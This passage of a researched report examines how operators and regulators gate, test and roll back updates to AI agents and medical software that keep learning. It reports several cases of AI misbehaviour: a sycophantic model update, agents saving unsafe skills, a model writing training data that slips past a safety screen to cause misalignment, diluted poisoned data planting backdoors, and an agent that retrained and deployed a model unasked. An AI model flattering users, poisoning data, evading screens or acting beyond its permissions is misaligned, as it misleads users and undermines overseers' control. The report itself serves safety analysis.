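A version that passes goes to a small group of users (a canary release). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also recommends shadow releases, in which the new version typically processes real requests but nobody receives its answers. The operator releases the new version to everyone if the results meet conditions set in advance, and otherwise restores the old one (a rollback).

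A total test score, like a refusal rate, can hide damage when new failures and fixes cancel out. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore decides whether to accept an update by checking which individual cases flip between pass and fail. But it takes these cases from the same set it uses to improve the agent, so an update could fit them without being better elsewhere. Lonkar's sequence avoids this by drawing new test cases for every candidate.

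Canary releases miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one task in 10,000, a release that covers 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and it takes about 30,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. The operator also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well in a small test with users because the test measured whether they liked the update.

Lonkar points out that a candidate shouldn't change itself during the canary release, because it would no longer be the version that passed the tests. The operator of an agent that keeps learning therefore has to pause its learning, or treat each new version as a new candidate.

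All of this takes time, and gates delay good updates as well as bad ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests stricter gates for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. That seems sensible, although a read-only assistant can still give dangerous advice.

### Useful once, or fit for general use?

An update can help with the task that produced it and still be a bad rule for other tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 683 papers, summarises this as "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". Promotion here means giving a lesson from one episode a more lasting, general or powerful role.

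One example is a note that a particular user wants the fastest option even if it costs more. The note is harmless when applied to that user, but if the agent turns it into a rule for everyone, it will choose more expensive options for people who didn't ask for them. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues set several conditions for a safe promotion. Suppose CodeBot's rule about skipping tests worked for 40 small changes in one project. Before the rule is used in other projects, someone with the right authority has to permit it, and whatever made it safe in the first project has to be true in the others as well. The operator must also have kept a record of the cases in which skipping tests went wrong, and must be able to trace anything later built on the rule in case it needs to be removed. Only rules that meet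 these safety conditions should be compared on usefulness. Otherwise a very useful rule could be given a role that nobody approved.

How much evidence an update needs before it takes effect can depend on how widely it will apply. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent could save a fact about one code repository for use only in that repository, and recheck the fact whenever it comes up. A change to a shared tool may need tests on new tasks and a way to reverse it.

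The survey also describes SkillMisevo-Bench, a benchmark that tested 21 setups in which agents wrote and saved their own skills. All 21 produced unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. An operator who checked only for harm in that session would have missed the unsafe skills stored in the other six setups.

### Why repeated approval fails

A gate has to tolerate small declines. Test scores vary by chance, so even an update that changes nothing will score slightly below the current version about half the time. But if the gate accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the current version, twenty updates in a row can each lose one point and pass, leaving the agent 20 points worse.

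Comparing every candidate with the released version solves this particular problem, but chance errors still accumulate, as false alarms do when an operator keeps repeating a test for drift. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of approving any given harmful update. If 100 harmful updates come up and the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%

and on average the gate approves five. Even if only ten of the 100 updates are harmful, the chance is still 40%. A 5% error rate may be reasonable for a single decision, but at Cursor's pace a gate would face 100 decisions in three weeks.

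### Approving updates to medical software

Drug regulators faced the problem of gradual decline long before AI agents existed. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

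They treat approval as online hypothesis testing. Each test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptable, and the gate approves the version only if new patient data make that assumption implausible. The process is "online" because proposals keep arriving, and the maker can use earlier results to decide what to propose next.

Two measures describe how well the software works. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new version *f*′ is acceptable compared with an old version *f* if

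*m*<sub>*k*</sub>(*f*′) ≥ *m*<sub>*k*</sub>(*f*) − ε<sub>*k*</sub> for every measure *k*

and *f*′ is better on at least one measure. Here *m*<sub>*k*</sub> is the score on measure *k*, and ε<sub>*k*</sub> is the largest decline the gate tolerates, which was 5 percentage points in the simulations.

This rule allows bio-creep even when every test gives the right answer. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. An update to 90% and 85% is acceptable, because it gains 3 points on one measure and loses only 4 on the other. A further update to 86% and 88% is also acceptable, because it is compared with the second version. But this third version is worse than the original on both measures.

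Feng and colleagues therefore call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved before it. They define two ways to measure how often this happens.

The Bad Approval Count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 time steps. A gate that controls the BAC has a fixed allowance for error. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If tests never dropped out, the allowance would gradually run out and the gate would be unable to approve even good updates.

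The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) let a maker earn more allowance through real improvement. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The bad approval ratio is

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

so one bad approval alongside four new benchmarks gives 1/5 = 0.2. A matching ratio limits the number of versions that wrongly become benchmarks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks here because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable compared with each other.

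They then simulated six policies in three settings, running each simulation 50 times. In the first setting, the maker's proposals slowly got worse. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the maker kept retraining the same kind of model on more data. The table gives specificity in per cent. Sensitivity followed a similar pattern.

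| Policy | How it treats a new version | Slow decline, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | More data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Rejects it and keeps the original | 78.7 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| Blind | Approves it without a test | – | 71.2 | 92.8 |
| Baseline | Compares it with the original | 77.8 | 74.9 | 88.4 |
| Reset | Compares it with the current version | 71.9 | 80.1 | 87.9 |
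| BAC | Compares it with every approved version and limits the count | 78.1 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| BABR | Makes similar comparisons and limits the ratios | 78.2 | 79.9 | 85.8 |

Reset lost almost 7 points to bio-creep in the slow decline. Feng and colleagues left Blind out of that setting because its software always ended up useless. Baseline resisted the slow decline but did badly when performance rose and fell, because once the software had become much better than the original, even a large fall left it good enough to pass. In the worst window, Baseline averaged 6.3 bad approvals, compared with 0.02 for Reset and none for BAC or BABR.

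The two stricter policies avoided both problems, but they approved good updates more slowly. With more data, every policy except Fixed ended at about 95%, but Blind reached that level much sooner. When each proposal was a large improvement, BAC and BABR averaged about 75% to 76% over the run, compared with 77% for Reset and 79% for Blind.

All of this assumes that the patients stay much the same. In a final simulation, different versions were better at different times. The BAC policy approved versions that were only temporarily ahead and ended at 63%, while the original version, left unchanged, ended at 77%. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was smaller, at 69% against 71%. A careful approval policy can therefore do worse than making no updates if it relies on outdated evidence.

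Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic gate can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with the gate handling updates in between.

### When the world keeps changing

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, extended this work to patients and medical practice that change over time. No single approval policy works best in every situation, so the method, called learning to approve (L2A), runs several policies side by side. Some approve new versions eagerly and others are cautious. After each batch of patient data, L2A changes the weight *w* of each policy according to

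*w*<sub>new</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>old</sub> × *e*<sup>−λ × loss</sup>

where the loss measures how badly the policy's choice did and λ sets how fast the weights change. In Feng's simulations, λ was about 1.6. If two policies start with equal weights and lose 0.1 and 0.3 per batch, the better one has 96% of the weight after ten batches.

L2A can also abstain, which in a hospital means passing the patient to a doctor or ordering another test. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss, δ. If every version of the software starts to do badly, L2A can shift towards always abstaining. Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss won't exceed δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance.

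In simulations of four patterns of change, L2A with 12 policies did at least as well as the best fixed policy in each. Feng also tested it on records of over 40,000 intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019. The software predicted deaths in hospital, and its simulated maker retrained it every quarter. The original version's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade, which shows that freezing software doesn't necessarily keep it safe. L2A kept the average loss near 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but nobody could have known in advance that it would work.

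The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the simulations, ε was 60% of δ, so the limit was 1.6 times the penalty for abstaining on every patient, and software that never made a prediction would have met it. The proof also assumes that at each step, conditions change only by a limited amount and the operator learns the right answer for a representative sample of cases. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient died, but the operator of a coding agent may not find out for years whether a piece of code had a security hole. Each abstention also leaves more work for a person.

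### One error budget for every update

*SGM* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that modify themselves. Its "Statistical Gödel Machine" is named after an older proposal for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. SGM accepts statistical evidence instead of proof, and spreads one error budget over all the changes the program will ever make.

Lonkar shows how to spread such a budget over an endless series of candidates. Candidate number *j* gets a share proportional to 1/*j*². With a total budget of 5%, the first candidate gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Because their shares are smaller, later candidates need stronger evidence. If a gate checks one main goal and one protected ability, then by Lonkar's formulas the 100th candidate needs almost three times as many test cases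 as the first to be equally likely to pass.

Lonkar's gate also corrects for a judge that is too generous. Many operators use a language model to score an agent's work, and an update might change the agent's style in a way that raises the scores without improving the work. For each candidate update, the gate therefore uses a more trusted method, such as human review, to score a separate sample. It then subtracts the judge's estimated overscoring and allowances for sampling error from the measured improvement.

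A simulation of this gate used series of ten candidates, each equally likely to be good (a true improvement of 0.25) or harmful (a decline of 0.10). The gate required an improvement of at least 0.05. When the judge overstated each candidate's improvement on the main goal by 0.25, harmful candidates appeared to improve by 0.15. A gate that used the judge's scores without correction approved at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series, while the corrected gate approved no harmful candidates. About three series would be expected to contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the uncorrected gate failed in almost every series where it could.

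But the corrected gate rejected about a third of the good candidates when it had 5,000 test cases and 5,000 checks of the judge for each measure. It needed 20,000 of each to approve them all. These results come from random numbers, not a real agent. They suggest that checking the judge can matter more than adding test cases, since the uncorrected gate still failed with 80,000 test cases.

An operator will eventually want to replace the version used as the reference, and each replacement could reopen the door to gradual decline. Lonkar therefore requires a separate test for each one. If the gate tolerates a loss of ε against the current reference, and a loss of ρ<sub>*k*</sub> when it replaces reference *k*, the total loss since the original is at most

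ε + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ρ<sub>*k*</sub>

If the allowed loss is one point per reference, twenty updates tested against the same reference can lose at most one point in total. If the operator replaces the reference five times, the limit rises to six points. The limit holds only if the error budget hasn't failed and the test tasks still come from the same mix. It also covers only the abilities on the protected list, and nobody can list every ability of a general-purpose agent that might matter.

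### Screening the training data

A gate can also act earlier, by choosing which experiences an agent trains on. The length of a training example's gradient shows how strongly the example would change the model's weights. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that harmless examples with long gradients did the most damage to safety.

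Bach and colleagues' method first discards examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low, which leaves about 68%. It then measures the gradient of each remaining example and trains on those whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, a fifth of the original batch. They tested it on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each model learned four subjects in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests, averaged over the four training stages.

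| Model | All examples, % | Random examples, % | Selected examples, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The random examples are the fairer comparison, because training on less data does less damage anyway. Using less data seems to explain almost half of the improvement for Llama, whose results also varied a lot between stages. Still, selection beat random choice on all three models. Models trained on the selected examples also scored about as well as models trained on all the examples, or better, on tests of maths, medicine and reading comprehension. Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

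The long gradients mostly came from examples with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. The models had learned to answer at length, so training on a one-word answer pushed them to change a lot. Bach and colleagues think this moves a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, and they found some evidence of this. Simply limiting the length of the gradients helped much less, and attacks on Qwen2.5 still succeeded 31.2% of the time, so the choice of examples seems to matter as well as the size of each step. The method increases computation by 51%.

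This filter reduces accidental damage, but it doesn't look for harmful content, and an attacker could probably write harmful examples with average gradients. Even a screen designed to catch harmful data can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues asked Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. An attacker who can keep submitting data and see what gets through has the same advantage as a maker who can keep proposing updates.

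Testing each batch of data separately isn't enough either. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, studied poisoned data that did little by itself. After the researchers added certain clean data, small models learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A gate could approve both batches without detecting their combined effect. Chen and colleagues describe similar findings for memories and skills that looked harmless separately but became dangerous in combination. Operators therefore need to test both the new data and, after each update, the whole agent with everything it has already learned.

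### Undoing an update

Rolling back a bad update is a weak substitute for testing it before release, because the problem has to be detected first. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared the two approaches on a robot system by inserting 12 faulty versions of its skills into four runs. A gate that tested each version before release rejected all 12. The rollback policy released every version and restored the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all the faults in three runs but none in the fourth, where the drops in performance were too small to trigger it.

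A rollback rule like this one can also miss a steady decline. If performance fell by 5% in every round, each result would be only about 10% below the median of the three before it. The rule would never trigger, even though performance would halve in 14 rounds.

How an operator should repair a bad update depends on where the agent stored it. In a memory store, the operator can delete one bad note and keep everything else, but the agent may already have copied the note into a summary or turned it into a skill. In one attack study that Chen and colleagues cite, 80% of attacks that worked through skills still succeeded after the researchers had deleted the original poisoned records. A proper rollback has to find these summaries and skills, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* adds that it must also restore search indexes, links to other software and settings derived from the deleted material.

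If an update changed the agent's weights, the operator can restore the old network exactly by loading a copy saved before the update, but this also erases everything useful the agent has learned since. Removing only the bad lesson is much harder. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, extra safety training recovered only part of what a model had lost. Operators can make removal easier by keeping new learning in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they can detach, but if one adapter holds six months of lessons, detaching it removes all of them.

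Restoring the weights may not be enough for an agent that also has a memory store. The restored model would still read notes written by the faulty version and might pick up the bad behaviour again. The operator should therefore save the weights, memory, tools and instructions together, and test the restored agent before returning it to users.

Rolling back an update cannot unsend an email or take back a leaked password. An agent can try to compensate for some actions, for example by refunding a payment. Lonkar recommends that operators identify irreversible actions before giving a new version access to them. Operators could require a person's approval for those actions during the canary release, or let the new version only propose them.

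Retrying an action can do harm. Suppose an agent orders a payment and the connection fails before the bank confirms it. If the operator then restores an older version of the agent that has no record of the order, the agent may pay twice. Chen and colleagues describe a system, AID-Guard, that prevents this by keeping a record of the original authorisation outside the agent's control. The system allows another attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect and can no longer go through.

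## What do regulators require of products that keep learning?

Many operators can decide whether to use an update gate, but for some products the law requires one. Regulators normally approve a product as it is when they examine it, so a later change needs either a new approval or one that covered the change in advance. Medical device regulators have done the most to develop advance approval, while aviation guidance has so far been written for frozen models.

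### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients. A manufacturer normally has to file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

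The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes and gives a reason for each. A protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

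The protocol has to keep test data separate from training data and set pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the latest version and the original, which helps prevent gradual decline through repeated approvals. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. It can repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. After each release, the manufacturer monitors the device's safety and performance and tells users what has changed.

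The guidance is only a set of recommendations, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan will generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the authorities can seize. The FDA issued a revised version in August 2025 that keeps the same three parts. As *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out, a plan still isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning.

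A plan can allow retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, support for another brand of scanner, or better performance for a subgroup that the device already covers, but the device has to keep its intended use. At a webinar in January 2025, FDA staff gave the hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed faster detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. Retraining made the system 20% faster and equally accurate, so the manufacturer could release the new version. Using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug would need a new application, because the plan didn't cover that change.

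### Updates that are automatic or local

The FDA's guidance explicitly covers devices that update themselves, a process the agency calls continuous learning. The plan should specify whether software or a person puts each change into effect, and how often changes will happen, anywhere from once a year to continuously. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting how far the device can change and discussing the plan with the agency early. The FDA promises only to consider such plans, and will weigh the benefits and risks of each device.

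The plan should also specify whether every device will change in the same way or whether versions will differ between hospitals or patients. If versions will differ, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify the differences, and the labelling should describe the version in use at each site.

An American hospital could in principle use a device that learns continuously, but there seems to be no public example of one. According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), devices on the market are generally locked after approval. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

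Even plans for occasional retraining are rare. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had an approved plan. Only 72% of these plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, so a device that learns continuously might be hard to spot.

A gradual decline in a device's accuracy is also hard to spot. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports in the FDA's adverse event database, which found the system inadequate for AI devices. A device that is slowly becoming less accurate may not have caused an adverse event, so there may be nothing to report. A change control plan can require the manufacturer to check for this, but most devices don't have one.

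China is much stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its regulator doesn't allow devices to learn while in use and requires that the same input always give the same result. If retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount, the manufacturer has to submit the device for review again. This rule could apply to many of the improvements that make retraining worthwhile.

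Regulators are trying to align their rules. Joint principles from the US, Canada and the UK, published by Britain's regulator as MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, recommend that plans include ways to detect and reverse a change. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It covers automatic and local changes much as the FDA does, but it isn't binding, and some countries may not accept such plans at all. An IMDRF draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), notes that adaptive models may need additional safeguards.

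### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to many sectors, but its main safety duties cover only high-risk systems. These include software used in hiring, education and credit assessment, as well as AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. Three of the Act's articles matter most for systems that keep learning.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to deal with any loops that remain. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and learns from whom employers hire would get little evidence about good applicants it had wrongly ranked low. Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, measures against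 poisoned training data. These requirements cover several causes of drift but set no numerical limits.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

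*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description has to be. "The model will retrain on new data" is probably too vague, but no developer can list the model's future weights. A sensible compromise would be to describe the data, the tests and the permitted range of performance, much as an FDA plan does.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is meant partly for systems that continue to "learn" after release. Developers also have to report serious incidents, such as deaths, but monitoring could reveal a gradual decline in performance that never causes one.

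Developers don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Under Article 111, these duties apply to most systems already on the market by the relevant date only after a significant change to their design. For a system that keeps learning, it may be hard to tell when many small changes add up to a significant one.

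### A diagnostic tool that retrains every month

Suppose a company sells a hospital software that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software retrains every month on data from the hospital's own patients.

In the US, the company could include a change control plan in its first application. The plan would list monthly retraining as a local change and explain why the hospital's patients differ enough from others to justify it. The update is manual if the company's staff check and release each version, and automatic if the software releases it. For automatic updates, the company should propose firm limits and talk to the FDA early.

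Each month, the company would test the new version on patients whose records it had kept out of training. It would compare the results with those of the original version and last month's. If the new version passed, the company could release it without a new application and update the hospital's labelling. If it failed, the hospital would keep the old version. If the FDA had approved the tool only for adults, the company couldn't use the plan to extend it to children.

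A single hospital may not have enough patients for a reliable monthly test. Suppose it treats 40 sepsis patients a month and reserves half of them for testing. If the tool detects 75% of those 20 cases, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would require about 800 test patients, which would take the hospital 40 months to collect. The company could add patients from other hospitals, but their data would be weaker evidence of how well the tool works at this one.

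Afdideh and colleagues tested a system for managing this kind of retraining, using a simple sepsis model and real patient records. Over five rounds of retraining on one hospital's patients, the model's sensitivity rose from 72.3% to 75.3%. The next update used data from another hospital and raised it to 80.9%, but after a further round it fell to 70.2%. That was above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original. The system allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so it referred the new version to clinicians.

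The drop from the previous version was much larger, at almost 11 points, although specificity rose from 88% to 95%. This is a good reason to compare a new version with both the original and the one just before it, as the FDA recommends. Afdideh and colleagues chose their limits for illustration, so a hospital would need to set its own.

They also tested a detector for changes in the patient population. It caught every switch between the two hospitals without false alarms in batches of 500 patients, but missed some in smaller batches. It used only input data, so it couldn't detect changes in which patients had sepsis.

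The tool could also create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 is meant to limit. Suppose 100 patients are developing sepsis and the tool flags 75 of them. Doctors treat those patients early, which prevents the full condition in 30 of them. The hospital's records then show 70 cases of sepsis, 45 of which the tool flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 64% instead of 75%. The 30 patients who avoided the full condition look like false alarms. Retraining on these records could make the tool stop flagging similar patients, and a test based on the same records would count that change as an improvement. To prevent this, the company could have doctors review the flagged cases, or it could account for early treatment when labelling the data.

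In the EU, the company would also have to comply with medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that an update to a model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Twelve assessments a year would hardly be practical. The cost and paperwork already lead many manufacturers to sell models that don't change.

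The European Commission proposed adding change control plans to medical device law in December 2025, but lawmakers were still negotiating the proposal in August 2026. From August 2028, Article 43 of the AI Act could exempt a medical device's monthly retraining from a new assessment under that Act. Device law would still apply, so the manufacturer might still need a new assessment for an update that the AI Act allows. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

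A hospital that builds the tool itself may avoid the usual assessment, because EU law has lighter rules for devices hospitals make for their own use. The proposed reform would loosen these rules further and let hospitals share such devices in some circumstances. Freyer and colleagues warn that this could leave AI tools in routine use for years without the outside checks required of commercial products.

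### Aircraft and cars

The AI Act mostly leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety laws. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its main AI guidance, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but only if their models finish learning before approval. An airline's data can still help improve a later model, but the manufacturer has to train and test that model before it flies.

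EASA is developing regulations based on this guidance, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first proposal, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). These terms describe whether training data come with the right answers, so including them doesn't mean that a model can keep learning in flight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists a third edition of the guidance and an extension to more kinds of AI, but the extension wouldn't necessarily include learning in operation.

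For cars, the main international rule on later changes is UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies. It treats a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. The manufacturer must check whether each update affects an approved system and, if necessary, get the approval extended. If installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

These rules work reasonably well for a driving model that the manufacturer retrains centrally and sends to every car. They are a poor fit for a model that changes its own weights on the road, because the manufacturer sends no update package and there may be no new version number to record. The requirement to recover from a failed installation also doesn't help if an update installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

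### Agents that learn separately for each user

A sepsis tool has one purpose, and its maker knows which hospitals use each version. A personal agent such as Meta's Muse can do many things, and each user's copy learns something different.

Change control plans depend on a stable intended use. Someone might ask an agent to organise a holiday today and check a contract tomorrow, so it has no single use for a plan to cover. Freyer and colleagues conclude that these plans don't accommodate open-ended adaptation, and that the EU's proposed reform doesn't address AI agents even in medicine.

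The AI Act's rules on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems, and an assistant that handles email and shopping probably isn't one. It might become one if an employer used it to screen job applicants. By then, it could have spent six months learning from its user without having to meet any of the requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including risk assessments for the most capable ones. But these rules apply to the underlying model, which may be identical for millions of users, while each agent's memory store is different. Zhao and colleagues found that what an agent stores in its memory can make it less safe.

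It is also unclear whether saving a memory counts as learning under these rules. The FDA's guidance mainly discusses changes to an AI model, and the AI Act doesn't specify whether a system that writes notes for itself "continues to learn". Counting only changes to weights would leave many of today's personal agents outside the rules, while counting every saved note could mean that one busy agent makes hundreds of regulated changes a day.

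The FDA's approach to local changes comes closest to dealing with agents that learn separately for each user, because it allows versions to differ between individual patients. But it relies on the manufacturer to define the permitted differences, test them and describe them to users. With several million users, testing every version would be extremely expensive, and no label could describe them all.

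Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap, because they work best when someone can connect a clear harm to a particular product. An agent that flatters its owner a little more each month may never cause an incident that anyone would report, and other users can't easily confirm the problem because their agents have learned different things.

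## Should deployed agents be allowed to keep learning, and in what form?

Current law allows most personal agents to keep learning, so their developers largely decide whether they do. Some researchers think it is a mistake to freeze an agent that could still improve. Others would accept learning only in forms that people can read and undo.

### The case against freezing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that many agents trained by reward should never stop learning. They mean agents that can never find the best way to behave because their world is too complicated, but that still get a trustworthy reward after release, such as whether a user accepted a suggestion. A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't need to keep learning, because more practice can't improve it.

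Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why conditions after release differ from those in training. An agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes its users' tastes. Outside conditions change too, for example when a robot's joints wear out. People change what they want from the agent, perhaps because of a new law. Some events are new to the agent, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible because it has never seen one.

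In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a driver-matching system that keeps learning from its results. Each match affects later ones, because sending a driver to one passenger moves that driver away from others. Before the global launch, Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies in live use. According to Behdin and colleagues, drivers completed millions of extra rides a year and annual revenue rose by over $30 million. However, a matching system has far fewer ways to do harm than an agent that runs commands on someone's computer.

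A small calculation shows why an agent that stops learning falls behind. Suppose it keeps an estimate *v* and adjusts it after each observation *r*:

*v*<sub>new</sub> = *v* + α(*r* − *v*)

If α is 1/*n* at the *n*th observation, *v* is the average of all observations so far, so the more there are, the less a new one can change it. Suppose the agent observes 0 a thousand times, and then the true value changes to 1. After a hundred more observations, the average is only 100/1,100 ≈ 0.09. With α fixed at 0.1, the estimate would be above 0.999.

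The fixed α also makes the agent forget. After 50 observations, the starting value makes up only 0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.5% of the estimate. This is useful if the starting value is an outdated price. But if it represents a habit from safety training, the agent will keep the habit only if new experience happens to support it. A neural network is much more complicated than one running estimate, but it faces a similar trade-off between adapting and remembering.

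Behdin and colleagues also deny that freezing is the safer choice. They argue that a fixed agent either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. Agents do sometimes degrade, and in Feng's hospital records the unchanged software's predictions got worse over a decade. But a less useful agent isn't necessarily more dangerous. If CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, has no information about a library released in March, it may write code that doesn't run, but it still refuses to write malware. Human intervention also gives someone a chance to test an update, so its risks have to be weighed against those of updating without it.

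### Would regular retraining be enough?

An operator could keep the agent frozen between periodic retrainings and run a full set of tests each time. Behdin and colleagues accept that this is also a kind of learning, but they object that people then decide when and how the agent changes, so it can adapt only as well as those people understand its situation. They would rather let the agent decide, especially in places that people know little about, such as other planets.

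How much performance an agent loses between retrainings depends on how fast the world changes. If a frozen agent loses *d* points of performance a month and the operator retrains it every *T* months, the average loss is *dT*/2. At one point a month, that is 1.5 points with retraining every three months and 0.5 with monthly retraining. A week of testing makes each version a week out of date at release, which adds about a quarter of a point. Continuous learning could therefore gain at most about 0.75 points over monthly retraining, which seems too little to justify giving up the tests. But monthly updates are too slow when demand for cars changes within minutes, as it does when a concert ends.

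One of the paper's main examples, Cursor's Tab model, is itself close to fast retraining. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor retrains it on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The dispute is therefore partly about how often to update a model and how much to test it between updates.

In a blog post, Goedecke argues that the hard part of continual learning is automating it. Developers already know how to keep updating a model's weights, but training needs constant human attention. After an agent retrained and replaced a model without being asked, Irregular called for controls wherever agents have access to weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model.

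Learning in the weights also makes it harder to switch to a better model, because the new model won't have what the old one learned. Goedecke compares this to having to hire a new, smarter engineer every six months. A company that had spent a year teaching its own copy of GPT-4o might not want to give it up, and would then miss any improvements in the newer model's safety training. Notes kept as text are easier to transfer, although a new model may interpret them differently.

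### Learning to correct mistakes

Continual learning could also make an agent safer. If CodeBot started copying passwords into log files, its operator could teach it to stop on the same day instead of waiting for the next release. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey of AI safety researchers, some of whom expected minor faults to become easier to fix. One suggestion was to put labelled examples of good and bad behaviour in an agent's memory. Behdin and colleagues add that an agent might adapt to new safety rules without its developer training a new model from scratch.

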